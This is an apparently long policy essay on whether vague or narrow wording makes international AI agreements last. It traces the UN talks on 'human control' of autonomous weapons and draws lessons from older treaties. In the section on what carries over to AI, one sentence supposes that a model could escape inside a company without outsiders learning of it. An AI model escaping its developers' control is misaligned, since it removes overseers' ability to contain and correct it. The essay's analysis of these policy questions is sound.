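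There is a small precedent from an unofficial dialogue in Munich in February 2025, where Chinese and American experts exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and gave their own definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Comparing definitions is a start, but two people can give the same definition and still classify a case differently. Many governments would also be new to the work. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

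Officials would probably agree more readily in an exercise than in a real emergency, when the company involved might be from their own country. A high score would therefore not prove that the clause works, but a low score would be stronger evidence that it doesn't, because officials who can't agree when nothing is at stake are unlikely to do better in an emergency.

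## "Human control" in the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have probably argued about "human control" of weapons for longer than about any other term in AI diplomacy. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* dates the talks to 2014, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began meeting in Geneva to discuss banning weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" and regulating others. Twelve years later they have a shared text but no settled meaning for the phrase, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years.

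### A forum where one state can stop everything

The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The main treaty is a framework, and most of its rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons want a sixth. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments that opposed a treaty could take part without agreeing that the talks should produce one.

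The consensus rule in the CCW covers procedure as well as substance, so one party can block a meeting's agenda and the others can't outvote it. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement".

The experts did make progress on defining the weapons they were discussing. *Rolling text*, the December 2025 working draft of the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person specified the type of target beforehand.

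### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The wording is hard to oppose, since no government wants to argue that human control should be meaningless. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons had already used a different phrase, requiring designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment differs from control, because a commander can exercise judgment before a launch and have no control afterwards. American officials also insisted that the "appropriate" level varies with the weapon and the situation, so it may sometimes be low.

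In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that avoided this choice. The principles say that "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that weapons comply with international law. Every government could accept this, because programming a weapon also counts as such interaction.

From 2024 the Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, tried to write something firmer. The July 2024 version of his rolling text had "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which Article 36 (2024) treated as another way of saying "meaningful human control". The November version replaced "involvement" with "control". It also prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36 (2025) saw wide support for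 combining a prohibition with positive duties in this way.

In 2025 the order of the nouns changed, and the phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combined the campaigners' word, "control", with the American one, "judgement", and added an adjective close to the Pentagon's "appropriate". The chair then asked delegations what they thought the phrase meant. One of the questions listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* was whether "context-appropriate" acknowledged that people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. That is the main question for a government that wants to send out weapons that find their own targets.

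While delegations discussed the phrase, the prohibition on weapons without human control disappeared from the text. In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft still called for control but did not make clear that a weapon without it should be illegal. The group said this mattered more to it than the exact term. The December draft says control is "needed to ensure" that weapons comply with the law, and that states "should" provide it through listed measures such as limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

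### A drone that loses contact

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone into a valley to find and destroy tanks, and limits it to a ten-kilometre square and four hours. Enemy jamming then cuts the radio link, and in the third hour a tank stops beside a clinic.

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with its military advantage, so the drone's strike may be unlawful regardless of the CCW. The competing phrases differ in what they require a person to be able to do about the strike. No state has ruled on this invented case, so the last column gives only a likely reading.

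| Wording | Who wanted it | What it would probably permit |
|---|---|---|
| "meaningful human control" | Campaign groups and the Red Cross | A much shorter search, or one in a place without civilians |
| "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The United States | The launch and the strike, if the commander had good reason to expect lawful attacks |
| "human-machine interaction" (2019) | All parties, as a compromise | Almost anything |
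| "human judgment and control" (2026) | China, Norway and Pakistan, among others | The launch, if the limits on area and time are tight enough |
| "control and human judgment" (2026) | Britain, Israel and Japan, among others | The launch, and perhaps a strike that only the drone's software could call off |
| A human "capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" (2026) | Ireland, with support from Pakistan and Colombia | No strike after the link fails, unless the drone stops by itself |

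The last three wordings come from the expert group's final session, which began on 31 August 2026. By then the main sentence no longer included "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph dealt with context. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon, shows that delegates spent much of that afternoon discussing whether "human" should come before "judgment and control" or only before "judgment".

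Israel's representative thought that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, could be read as continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Pakistan's thought that "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest that a machine could control itself. Shortly afterwards, Finland's delegate pointed out that the "self-control of the system" could abort an attack, which was more or less the idea that worried Pakistan.

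Singapore raised a difficulty with the strictest wording: an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a human to intervene usefully. Norway's delegate, whose proposal resembled Ireland's, replied that the proposal did not require constant control. It required only that people be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law called for one. On that reading, Norway and Singapore could agree about the air-defence system. They might still disagree about the drone, because someone has hours to notice the clinic if the link works.

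Pakistan's delegate came closest to identifying the real disagreement. That morning, the United States had proposed that people should give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this and thought the two sides were closer than they seemed. In its view, they still disagreed about whether a commander only had to act carefully or also had to be able to constrain the weapon. The commander in the valley, for example, may have been as careful as possible but still can't stop the drone.

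China's position shows how little a government's choice of phrase can reveal. Its delegate called human control a core element and supported the order that Norway and Pakistan preferred. In the same speech, the delegate objected to listing limits on an operation's duration and geographical scope, and to a rule against the weapon changing its parameters after activation. China therefore backed one of the stronger phrases but opposed several measures that would specify what it requires. In the bilateral talks of November 2026, too, China's phrase about human control was broader than the American one.

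By then, much of the practical dispute was about the list of measures. Israel wanted the text to say that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors the law of war, regarded the items as a minimum and warned against making them optional. Pakistan did not want "a menu", though it was willing to leave open whether the list was mandatory. Norway praised the chair's introduction to the list because it did not specify whether the measures were mandatory or optional.

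Ukraine's delegate said that leaving "control" and "judgment" without full definitions could be "a deliberate strategy", but that states should then choose it "with our eyes open". He wanted the text to keep some criteria because he feared that certain actors would exploit the gap.

### The September deletions

The chair's package changed during the week. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes diplomats as saying that a majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. One senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026) summarises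 a Washington Post account of about 15 hours of talks with the cameras off. The United States and Russia reportedly brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

The expert group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the report with describing what an autonomous weapon is, affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricting weapons that cannot comply. But the report's scope had narrowed from international law as a whole to the law of war, and the references to design and development had been removed. According to the Post's sources, a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike had also been removed, and that deletion would matter most to the clinic.

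The adopted report also does not mention ethical considerations. Under the December draft, states were to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when people oversee these weapons. At the final session, Israel had objected that putting legal and ethical considerations in the same sentence as the chain of command was confusing, while Cameroon wanted the text to take account of ethical risks. Human Rights Watch also lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the losses. The December draft didn't contain those words either, so either drafters restored them before September or Human Rights Watch was comparing the report with an older version.

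The word "bias" seems to have caused less trouble here than in civilian AI agreements. The December draft had one clause on unintended bias, including bias in data sets, and another on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Neither account of the September cuts mentions these clauses. Armies have their own reasons to avoid both kinds of bias, since a system that mistakes tractors for tanks wastes ammunition as well as killing civilians.

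### Five days in November

By September, 76 states supported negotiating on the basis of the experts' draft, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Of the 76, 70 were parties to the CCW. These figures come from Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the campaign Stop Killer Robots. It also counts 130 states that support a binding instrument in general, though some of them have not endorsed this draft. The 76 states had backed versions from before the September deletions, so they had not necessarily endorsed the text that remained.

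The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. The dispute was over the rules for observers, not the meaning of "control". Russia wanted organisations with observer status to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and it wanted the whole observer session to stop if any party complained about a breach. Løvold says Moscow's target was the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the Russian conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected to them. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting their agendas.

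Delegates did get to the main question. By mid-conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. But the consensus rule gave the opponents no reason to care about the count. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the mandate as it changed:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
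- By Thursday evening, the operative parts were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, the screen showed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- Overnight, it became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption went too.
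- At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly refused the two o'clock version because it objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message that week (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

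The American position is harder to pin down. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had predicted that both countries would resist binding rules, and at the conference the United States favoured voluntary norms, according to Jurist. A Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate. Under a consensus rule, one government can take the blame for an outcome that others also want. Because Russia refused first, American diplomats never had to say whether they would accept "negotiate" at two in the morning, once the text no longer promised a treaty.

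The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide afterwards whether the instrument is binding. Interpretations of this mandate differed within hours. Switzerland's foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward", while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risks, called it "an empty agreement". The summary in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but the same outlet's headline included the phrase "no firm commitment".

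### What twelve years of vagueness bought

The talks have kept Russia and Ukraine, and China and the United States, working on one draft, which few other forums on military AI have done. The shared description of an autonomous weapon is useful even if the talks fail, because negotiators elsewhere could copy it and a treaty on these weapons would first need a common description. The ICRC valued the description enough to ask states, in an August working paper (ICRC, 2026), not to weaken it or reduce its scope.

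The affirmation that lawful use requires human control and judgment is less useful. The United States and Russia both argue that existing law is sufficient, so each can read the sentence as describing what its forces already do. The prohibition on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war also adds little, since using such a weapon was already illegal. Two governments could adopt the whole report and still disagree about the drone in the valley, so the text fails the second survival test, common application.

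Negotiating the wording has also taken a long time. Armies were already using weapons with some autonomy in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East while the experts revised the text. If the experts treat the September report as agreed language in 2027, supporters of the deleted safeguards will need consensus to restore them.

The phrase is only partly to blame for this, however. A precise duty would probably have failed sooner, since a government that opposes any binding rule will not accept one just because "control" is well defined.

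### The wording or the rule?

The UN General Assembly offers a way to tell the two apart, because it deals with the same weapons in language that is no more settled but can decide by majority vote. Its disarmament committee approved resolutions on autonomous weapons with 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026 the number in favour was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Russia voted against the first three. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one, after its change of government.

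Texts with vague wording can evidently be adopted where a majority is enough. The CCW has 128 parties, so 65 would make a majority, and 70 had already supported negotiations by September. They could have won a negotiating mandate in a vote. The consensus rule therefore explains the lack of a mandate better than vague wording does.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the Assembly's resolutions mostly asked for reports and consultations. A government that votes for a consultation has not accepted any limit on its weapons, and some of the 163 might have hesitated over a treaty. A majority also cannot bind the minority, so a CCW vote in November would probably have led to talks on a protocol that the United States and Russia would not join. Some supporters would accept that. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants a parallel process modelled on the treaties against anti-personnel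 mines and cluster munitions. States concluded both treaties outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

The rule also affects the wording, because it favours ambiguous words such as "instrument" and "elaborate". Every delegate knew what "negotiate" meant, so it was not a contested term in the sense used here. Russia had a problem with the word because its meaning was clear.

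### What to watch until 2028

The new mandate leaves the legal force of the instrument open, so the talks can test why the United States and Russia object. If the experts write firm limits on how long and how far an autonomous weapon may search for targets, and both states accept them as voluntary guidelines, their objection would appear to be mainly to binding law. If they remove the limits even from a voluntary text, they object to the limits themselves, and no choice of legal form or adjective will help much.

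Delegations could also give written judgments on the same few cases, including Singapore's missile defence and a drone that has lost contact, as officials might with AI incidents. Governments may be reluctant because an honest answer could reveal how their own systems work.

Russia can repeat its fight over the agenda at any session. The timing is also a problem for states that want binding rules. The mandate ends in 2028, and the next American president takes office in January 2029, so the present administration will set the American position throughout the drafting. Those states will have to decide, probably before then, whether to keep drafting with the United States and Russia or start again without them.

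## Do vague or narrow agreements last?

The autonomous weapons talks have not produced a final text, so evidence of what happens to vague wording once governments have to act on it must come from older agreements. The conventions against hijacking and bombing suggest that narrow texts last, and Resolution 242 suggests that a vague text can last for decades while governments still disagree about how to apply it. But advocates of either approach could pick an example that suits them, so it is better to start with studies that compare many countries or many agreements.

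### "Shall" and "may"

States tend to save firm wording for duties they find easy. If they carry out the firm parts of an agreement and neglect the vague parts, the wording may have had no effect. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided this problem by studying a text that governments had almost no chance to weaken.

The Paris Principles are a non-binding UN standard for national human rights institutions, independent bodies that promote rights and often investigate complaints. In 1991, fifty people from 35 countries, few of them representing governments, met in Paris for three days. Four participants wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993. Some useful features were worded weakly or left out, largely because the drafters knew little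 about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, officials who investigate citizens' grievances.

Linos and Pegram looked for 22 safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries. The Principles recommend eight of them firmly, usually with "shall", and nine flexibly, with "may", vague terms or conditions. They don't mention the other five. Institutions that predated the meeting had 63 per cent of the firmly worded features and 64 per cent of the flexibly worded ones, and experts did not think the firm group was any easier to introduce. The two groups therefore started level, but they did not stay level:

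| Estimated chance that an institution had a given safeguard | Set up before Paris | Set up after Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible wording, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Flexible wording, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

Flexible wording made no visible difference in democracies, but in authoritarian states it was associated with a fall of 20 percentage points. Linos and Pegram suspect that these governments focused on what outsiders could easily check and compensated by doing less elsewhere.

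Chile, a democracy that had recently been a dictatorship, shows how this can happen. Of the institutions that predated Paris, 94 per cent could hear complaints from individuals, but the Principles recommended this power only weakly. When Chile was designing its institute, created in 2009, a minister cited the Principles to argue that the power was not essential. A UN official objected that the institute would be the only one in Latin America without it.

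The fall among authoritarian states is the less certain finding, because the study compares different countries before and after 1991 and its sample included only 30 authoritarian states. The study also measures how governments designed their institutions, not how they treated people. A network of the institutions themselves also reinforced the firm wording by giving "A" grades to those that met the firm recommendations.

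These figures cover only countries that set up an institution, so they may miss another advantage of flexible wording. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have set one up sooner under a looser standard. Firm wording can therefore help a text pass the second survival test, common application, but make it harder to pass the first, adoption by the needed states.

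### When vague wording suits the problem

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has built a dataset of agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. In the working paper *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong (2012) used 234 of them to study why human rights treaties are so vague. Trained coders judged how easily an outsider could tell whether a state was complying. They rated 39 per cent of the human rights agreements as somewhat or very vague, compared with 30 per cent of environmental, 19 per cent of security and 2 per cent of economic agreements. Koremenos's later book chapter, *(Im)precision and reservations* (2016), gives almost the same figures for human rights and economics.

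Koremenos and Hong attribute the difference to the kind of problem the states were trying to solve. Suppose two governments agree to abolish child labour, but one defines a child as anyone under 18 and the other as anyone under 15. Each would like the other to adopt its standard, but both still prefer this agreement to none. Now suppose two superpowers promise to "reduce" their missiles, and one scraps half of them while the other scraps a handful. The one that scrapped half would have been better off without a treaty. Koremenos and Hong call the second situation a coordination problem, because the parties have to settle on one outcome to benefit at all.

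The odds of a more precise text were about six times higher for agreements with a coordination problem than for those where states merely preferred different standards. Once the researchers allowed for this and for the number of parties, human rights agreements were no longer significantly vaguer than others. But each problem had to be inferred from the agreement's goals and history. Koremenos helped with this and also helped settle disagreements over the coding of the texts, so the two judgements were not completely independent.

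The paper doesn't measure how long the agreements survived, but it offers some evidence that vague commitments can become stricter. The 1948 Universal Declaration does not explicitly ban the death penalty, the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights restricts it, and protocols from the 1980s abolish it with an exception for wartime. States have also withdrawn reservations from more than half of the 13 sampled human rights agreements that had them. However, they have withdrawn only one of 37 reservations to the racial discrimination convention, whose ban on racist propaganda conflicts with free speech guarantees in several constitutions, including the American one. A dispute like that is unlikely to go away with time, and American objections to some uses of the word "safety" may be of the same kind.

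### Agreements to stop fighting

Studies of ceasefires measure whether agreements last, but they look at flexible procedures or the strength of an agreement, not at vague wording. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, examined 50 agreements from 1989 to 2008 and counted up to five sources of flexibility in each, such as a clause allowing amendments, a plan for further talks or no statement that the text was binding. Agreements with more of these were more likely to break down. Park argues that this is because a group that has given up its weapons may not survive even one violation, and because planned renegotiation gives each side a reason to hold back or to fight for a better position.

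The result may partly reflect the wars themselves. Of the 45 agreements with at least one flexible feature, 37 came during the fighting or as it stopped, when peace was most fragile anyway. Park warns against treating the link as causal.

Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) also supports firmness, finding that peace after a war lasts longer when the agreement is stronger. There is less evidence on narrowness. A study summarised in Peace Science Digest found that civil war agreements with more provisions were less effective at keeping the peace. Badran, using data on peace within states from 1946 to 2010, found that agreements designed to deal with every obstacle to cooperation did most to prevent further war. Both findings can be right if long agreements often follow difficult wars, and if an agreement can have many provisions and still miss the obstacle that matters. Neither finding suggests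 that brevity alone makes an agreement last.

Many governments don't want their agreements to last indefinitely. In the Koremenos sample, described in *The Continent of International Law*, over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had a planned end date. If an AI commitment expired after three years and governments then renewed it, it would not have failed.

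### A water treaty in a drought

Israel and Jordan included an annex on water in their 1994 peace treaty. Talozi, Altz-Stamm and colleagues (2019) describe its allocation terms as detailed, and many were exact quantities. Other parts were much looser. For example, the two countries promised to cooperate in finding another 50 million cubic metres a year for Jordan, but didn't settle where the water would come from or who would pay. The annex also had no rule for sharing a shortage.

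The geographer Itay Fischhendler concluded that negotiators had left several of these gaps on purpose. In *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008), he explains that some let each government present the treaty differently at home, which defused opposition. Others were meant to let the two sides adjust the supply in a crisis without renegotiating. Israel was much stronger than the other party, both governments were sensitive about sovereignty, and nobody could predict the rain.

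The crisis came within five years, when rainfall in the Jordan Valley fell by about 60 per cent in the winter of 1998–99. Under the treaty and a 1997 agreement, Israel owed Jordan about 55 million cubic metres of water a year, much of it for drinking in Amman. In March 1999 Israeli officials told Jordan they needed to halve that year's supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water Shortage Creates Tension for Israel, Arabs*. King Hussein, who had made peace with Israel, had died the month before, and Israel was about to hold an election. The news agency JTA reported that the governments put the issue on hold while they looked for a compromise, and that Jordan asked the United States for help.

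The treaty's flexibility was meant to spare the parties a renegotiation, but it led to one at an especially bad time. *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008) argues that when politics and water supplies are both unstable, the parties no longer see clarifying a clause as a bilateral matter of sharing a resource, and settling it becomes much harder. Fischhendler also found that this difficulty does not rise steadily. Past a certain threshold, a disagreement can turn into a conflict very quickly, although there are early signs.

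One treaty isn't enough evidence to show where such a threshold lies. The ambiguity may have helped both governments get the treaty accepted at home, and the peace survived the drought, so it wasn't simply a mistake. But water has not become any easier to discuss. INSS's *Thirty Years of the Peace Agreement with Jordan* (2024) describes Jordanian villages near the Israeli border that go without water for two weeks or more.

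### The narrow ban on cloning that nobody got

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned embryo to produce a child. Hardly any government defended the practice, so banning it looked like an ideal case for a treaty with a narrow technical scope.

The United States, Costa Rica, the Holy See and others also wanted to ban research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it to obtain its stem cells. They argued that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly accept research cloning. They also thought that once laboratories had made cloned embryos, nobody could reliably prevent someone from implanting one. Britain, Belgium, China and other countries that allowed the research, or wanted to keep the option, would not accept the wider ban.

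In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter for two years. The full Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the two camps were no closer in 2004 and gave up on a treaty in favor of a declaration. The Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Since "inasmuch as" can mean either "because" or "to the extent that", a government can read the sentence as a ban on all human cloning or only on the forms it considers incompatible with human dignity. Even so, Britain voted against the declaration and announced that research cloning would remain legal there.

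The Council of Europe had already adopted a narrow ban. Its 1998 protocol forbids creating "a human being" genetically identical to another and leaves it to each country's law to define a human being. The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean a person who has been born. But Britain and Germany have never joined the parent convention. British law was too permissive to comply with the convention, while many Germans thought it protected embryos too little.

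The wider dispute became less urgent once researchers could turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells without using an embryo. They could do this by 2007, and research cloning then mattered less than both camps had expected. But the UN did not go back to the narrow treaty. UNESCO's bioethics committee reopened the subject in 2008, and by 2011 there was still no agreement to negotiate one.

### "Gender" in the Rome Statute

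The treaty that created the International Criminal Court, adopted in Rome in 1998, makes it a crime against humanity to persecute a group because of its gender. Women's rights advocates and many Western governments wanted the word to cover the roles that societies assign to women and men. The Holy See and a number of Arab governments wanted it to mean biological sex, partly because they feared a broader meaning would protect homosexuality. The compromise defines "gender" as "the two sexes, male and female, within the context of society" and rules out any other meaning. Each side could cite part of this definition to support its own reading.

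The definition then went largely untested for about two decades. The court's prosecutors adopted the social reading in a 2014 policy paper, and in 2022 they said that gender persecution could include attacks on people for their sexual orientation or gender identity. Judges first sent a charge of gender persecution to trial in 2019, in a case about the occupation of Timbuktu in Mali. Judges convicted the defendant of other crimes in 2024, but not of gender persecution. In July 2025 judges issued arrest warrants for two Taliban leaders for persecuting women, girls and people who did not conform to the Taliban's policy on gender identity or expression.

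Conservative negotiators could reasonably say they did not agree to this in 1998. The word got into the treaty because it was ambiguous, and a court they had helped create then began to decide its meaning, so far mostly in their opponents' favour. A government that accepts an ambiguous term should therefore consider who will interpret it at least as carefully as the wording itself.

The wording also held up poorly when it was reused. In 2017 the UN's International Law Commission copied the definition of "gender" into draft articles for a new treaty on crimes against humanity. After criticism from governments and campaigners, the commission removed the definition in 2019 and left the term undefined. Some governments have since asked for it to be restored.

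### The cyber norms

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for the use of computer networks. One is that a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" activity that violates international law and intentionally damages another state's critical infrastructure. Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical, and the norms include no method for proving knowledge or intent.

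On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Britain and the United States later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, which Russia denies.

The next group of experts tried to specify how international law applies to cyber operations. It failed in June 2017, when Cuba publicly rejected references to self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war. Russia and China reportedly sympathised with Cuba. The Assembly then created two rival forums, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 2015 norms by consensus in 2021, and one added guidance on each norm. In July 2025, under another American administration, states agreed by consensus to set up a permanent UN forum on the subject.

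The norms have lasted, though partly because a government can endorse them without changing what its hackers do. Supporters can answer that victims now have an agreed standard to cite when they accuse someone. The most practical result so far is probably a directory of national contact points that the UN launched in 2024, which is narrow, specific and not very controversial.

### The survival tests applied

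| Text | Do the needed states adopt it? | Do they apply it alike? | Does it outlast changes of government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Principles, 1991 | Mostly: over 100 countries have an institution, but not China | Largely for the firm parts, not for the flexible ones | Mostly: the institutions' designs have been stable |
| Israel–Jordan water annex, 1994 | Yes | Not in the 1999 drought | Yes |
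| "Gender" in the Rome Statute, 1998 | Partly: about 120 states belong, but not the United States, China or Russia | Unclear for two decades; judges are now deciding | Yes in the Statute, but the commission dropped it from a new draft |
| Cyber norms, 2015 | Yes | No | Yes, with reaffirmations in 2021 and 2025 |
| Cloning declaration, 2005 | No: Britain, China and South Korea voted against it | No | It still stands, but it asks too little to be a real test |

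The vague texts did much better on the third test than on the second. A new government has little reason to abandon a text it can interpret as it likes, so survival alone is a poor measure of success. These five cases can't give a success rate, because they were chosen for being well known. The selection leaves out vague texts that have been forgotten and precise drafts that were never adopted.

### What carries over to AI

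Linos and Pegram's finding is the most encouraging one for AI negotiators, because the Paris Principles were not binding either. Firm wording changed what governments did without a court or a treaty. The promises AI companies made in Seoul show a similar pattern so far. Many companies published a safety policy, as the promises specifically required, but they differ widely on how much risk is intolerable, which each could define for itself. This is only weak support, because publishing a policy was also the easier task. Firm wording will probably achieve less when nobody can check compliance. Anyone can read the law that sets up a human rights institution, but outsiders may never learn that a model escaped inside a company.

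The distinction between kinds of problem should carry over too, because it depends on what the parties stand to lose, not on the technology. If one country reads "inclusive" as a duty to subsidise computing power and another as a duty to translate a website, neither is worse off than without the agreement. A pause in training dangerous models is more like the missile treaty. A government that stops training while its rival reads "dangerous" more narrowly and continues may wish it had never signed. An incident channel falls in between, because a missed call usually does limited harm but does a great deal if the other side thinks it is under attack.

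The cloning talks show that a narrow clause can look like permission for whatever it leaves out. A government that wants to ban AI from all decisions to kill might oppose a ban limited to nuclear launches, for fear of legitimising the rest. Adding a sentence such as "Nothing in this agreement implies acceptance of any other use" might help. It would probably not have satisfied the opponents of research cloning, who also had a practical argument about enforcement.

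The older evidence on durability is less useful for AI because the technology changes so quickly. The water treaty was five years old when drought tested it. The UN's scientific panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continues, experts who review a threshold once a year would find agents handling tasks three to eight times as long as at the previous review. Governments can adapt vague wording to such changes only if they agree on how, which Israel and Jordan did not manage in time. An exact figure stays clear but may soon be too high or too low.

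A drafter could keep the figure and settle in advance who may change it, by what date, and what applies if the states can't agree. Park found that planned renegotiation was associated with more violations, which is a reason for some caution. Rival AI powers differ from disarmed rebels, but they might reason in much the same way if either feared that one violation could give the other a decisive lead. They would have less to fight over if they reviewed only the technical annex and left the duty unchanged.

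### A record that would settle it

Researchers could study AI agreements the way Linos and Pegram studied human rights institutions. They would split each text into separate promises and classify the wording of each as firm or flexible before they knew the outcome. Independent experts would rate how difficult each promise was, so that the effect of firm wording would not be confused with the effect of an easy task. The researchers would then record whether each government had kept the promise after one, three and five years. They should include forgotten promises, such as the Seoul ministers' plan to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit.

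Testing whether governments keep firm and flexible promises at different rates would take more promises than the summits have produced so far, and very few of those are firm. If governments kept 80 per cent of firm promises and 60 per cent of flexible ones, researchers would need about 80 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In practice they would need more, because promises in the same text tend to succeed or fail together.

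A log of real incidents would be quicker. For every AI incident either government learned about, Washington and Beijing could record whether each thought it had to notify the other, when it did so, and whether the other agreed that a notice was due. Even twenty entries would show whether the two governments apply the word "incident" the same way. Both might want to keep the log secret, however. If a later administration in Washington kept sending notices about embarrassing American failures, the commitment would have passed the hardest version of the third test.

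## What is lost when ethics language is removed

A commitment can be firm, narrow and durable and still do nothing for most of the people AI harms. Opponents of decoupling expect five losses when negotiators remove wording on rights, fairness and inclusion: protection from harms such as bias, surveillance and lost work; legal grounds for complaint; reasons for poorer states to take part; public funding and staff; and limits on governments that use "safety" to justify censorship. Officials in London and Washington were fairly open in 2025 about which subjects they were dropping, but it is harder to establish whether anyone is less protected as a result.

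### What the renamed institutes cover now

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was handling elsewhere. It would study serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Under the terms of the letter, it could also study dangers that come from the models themselves.

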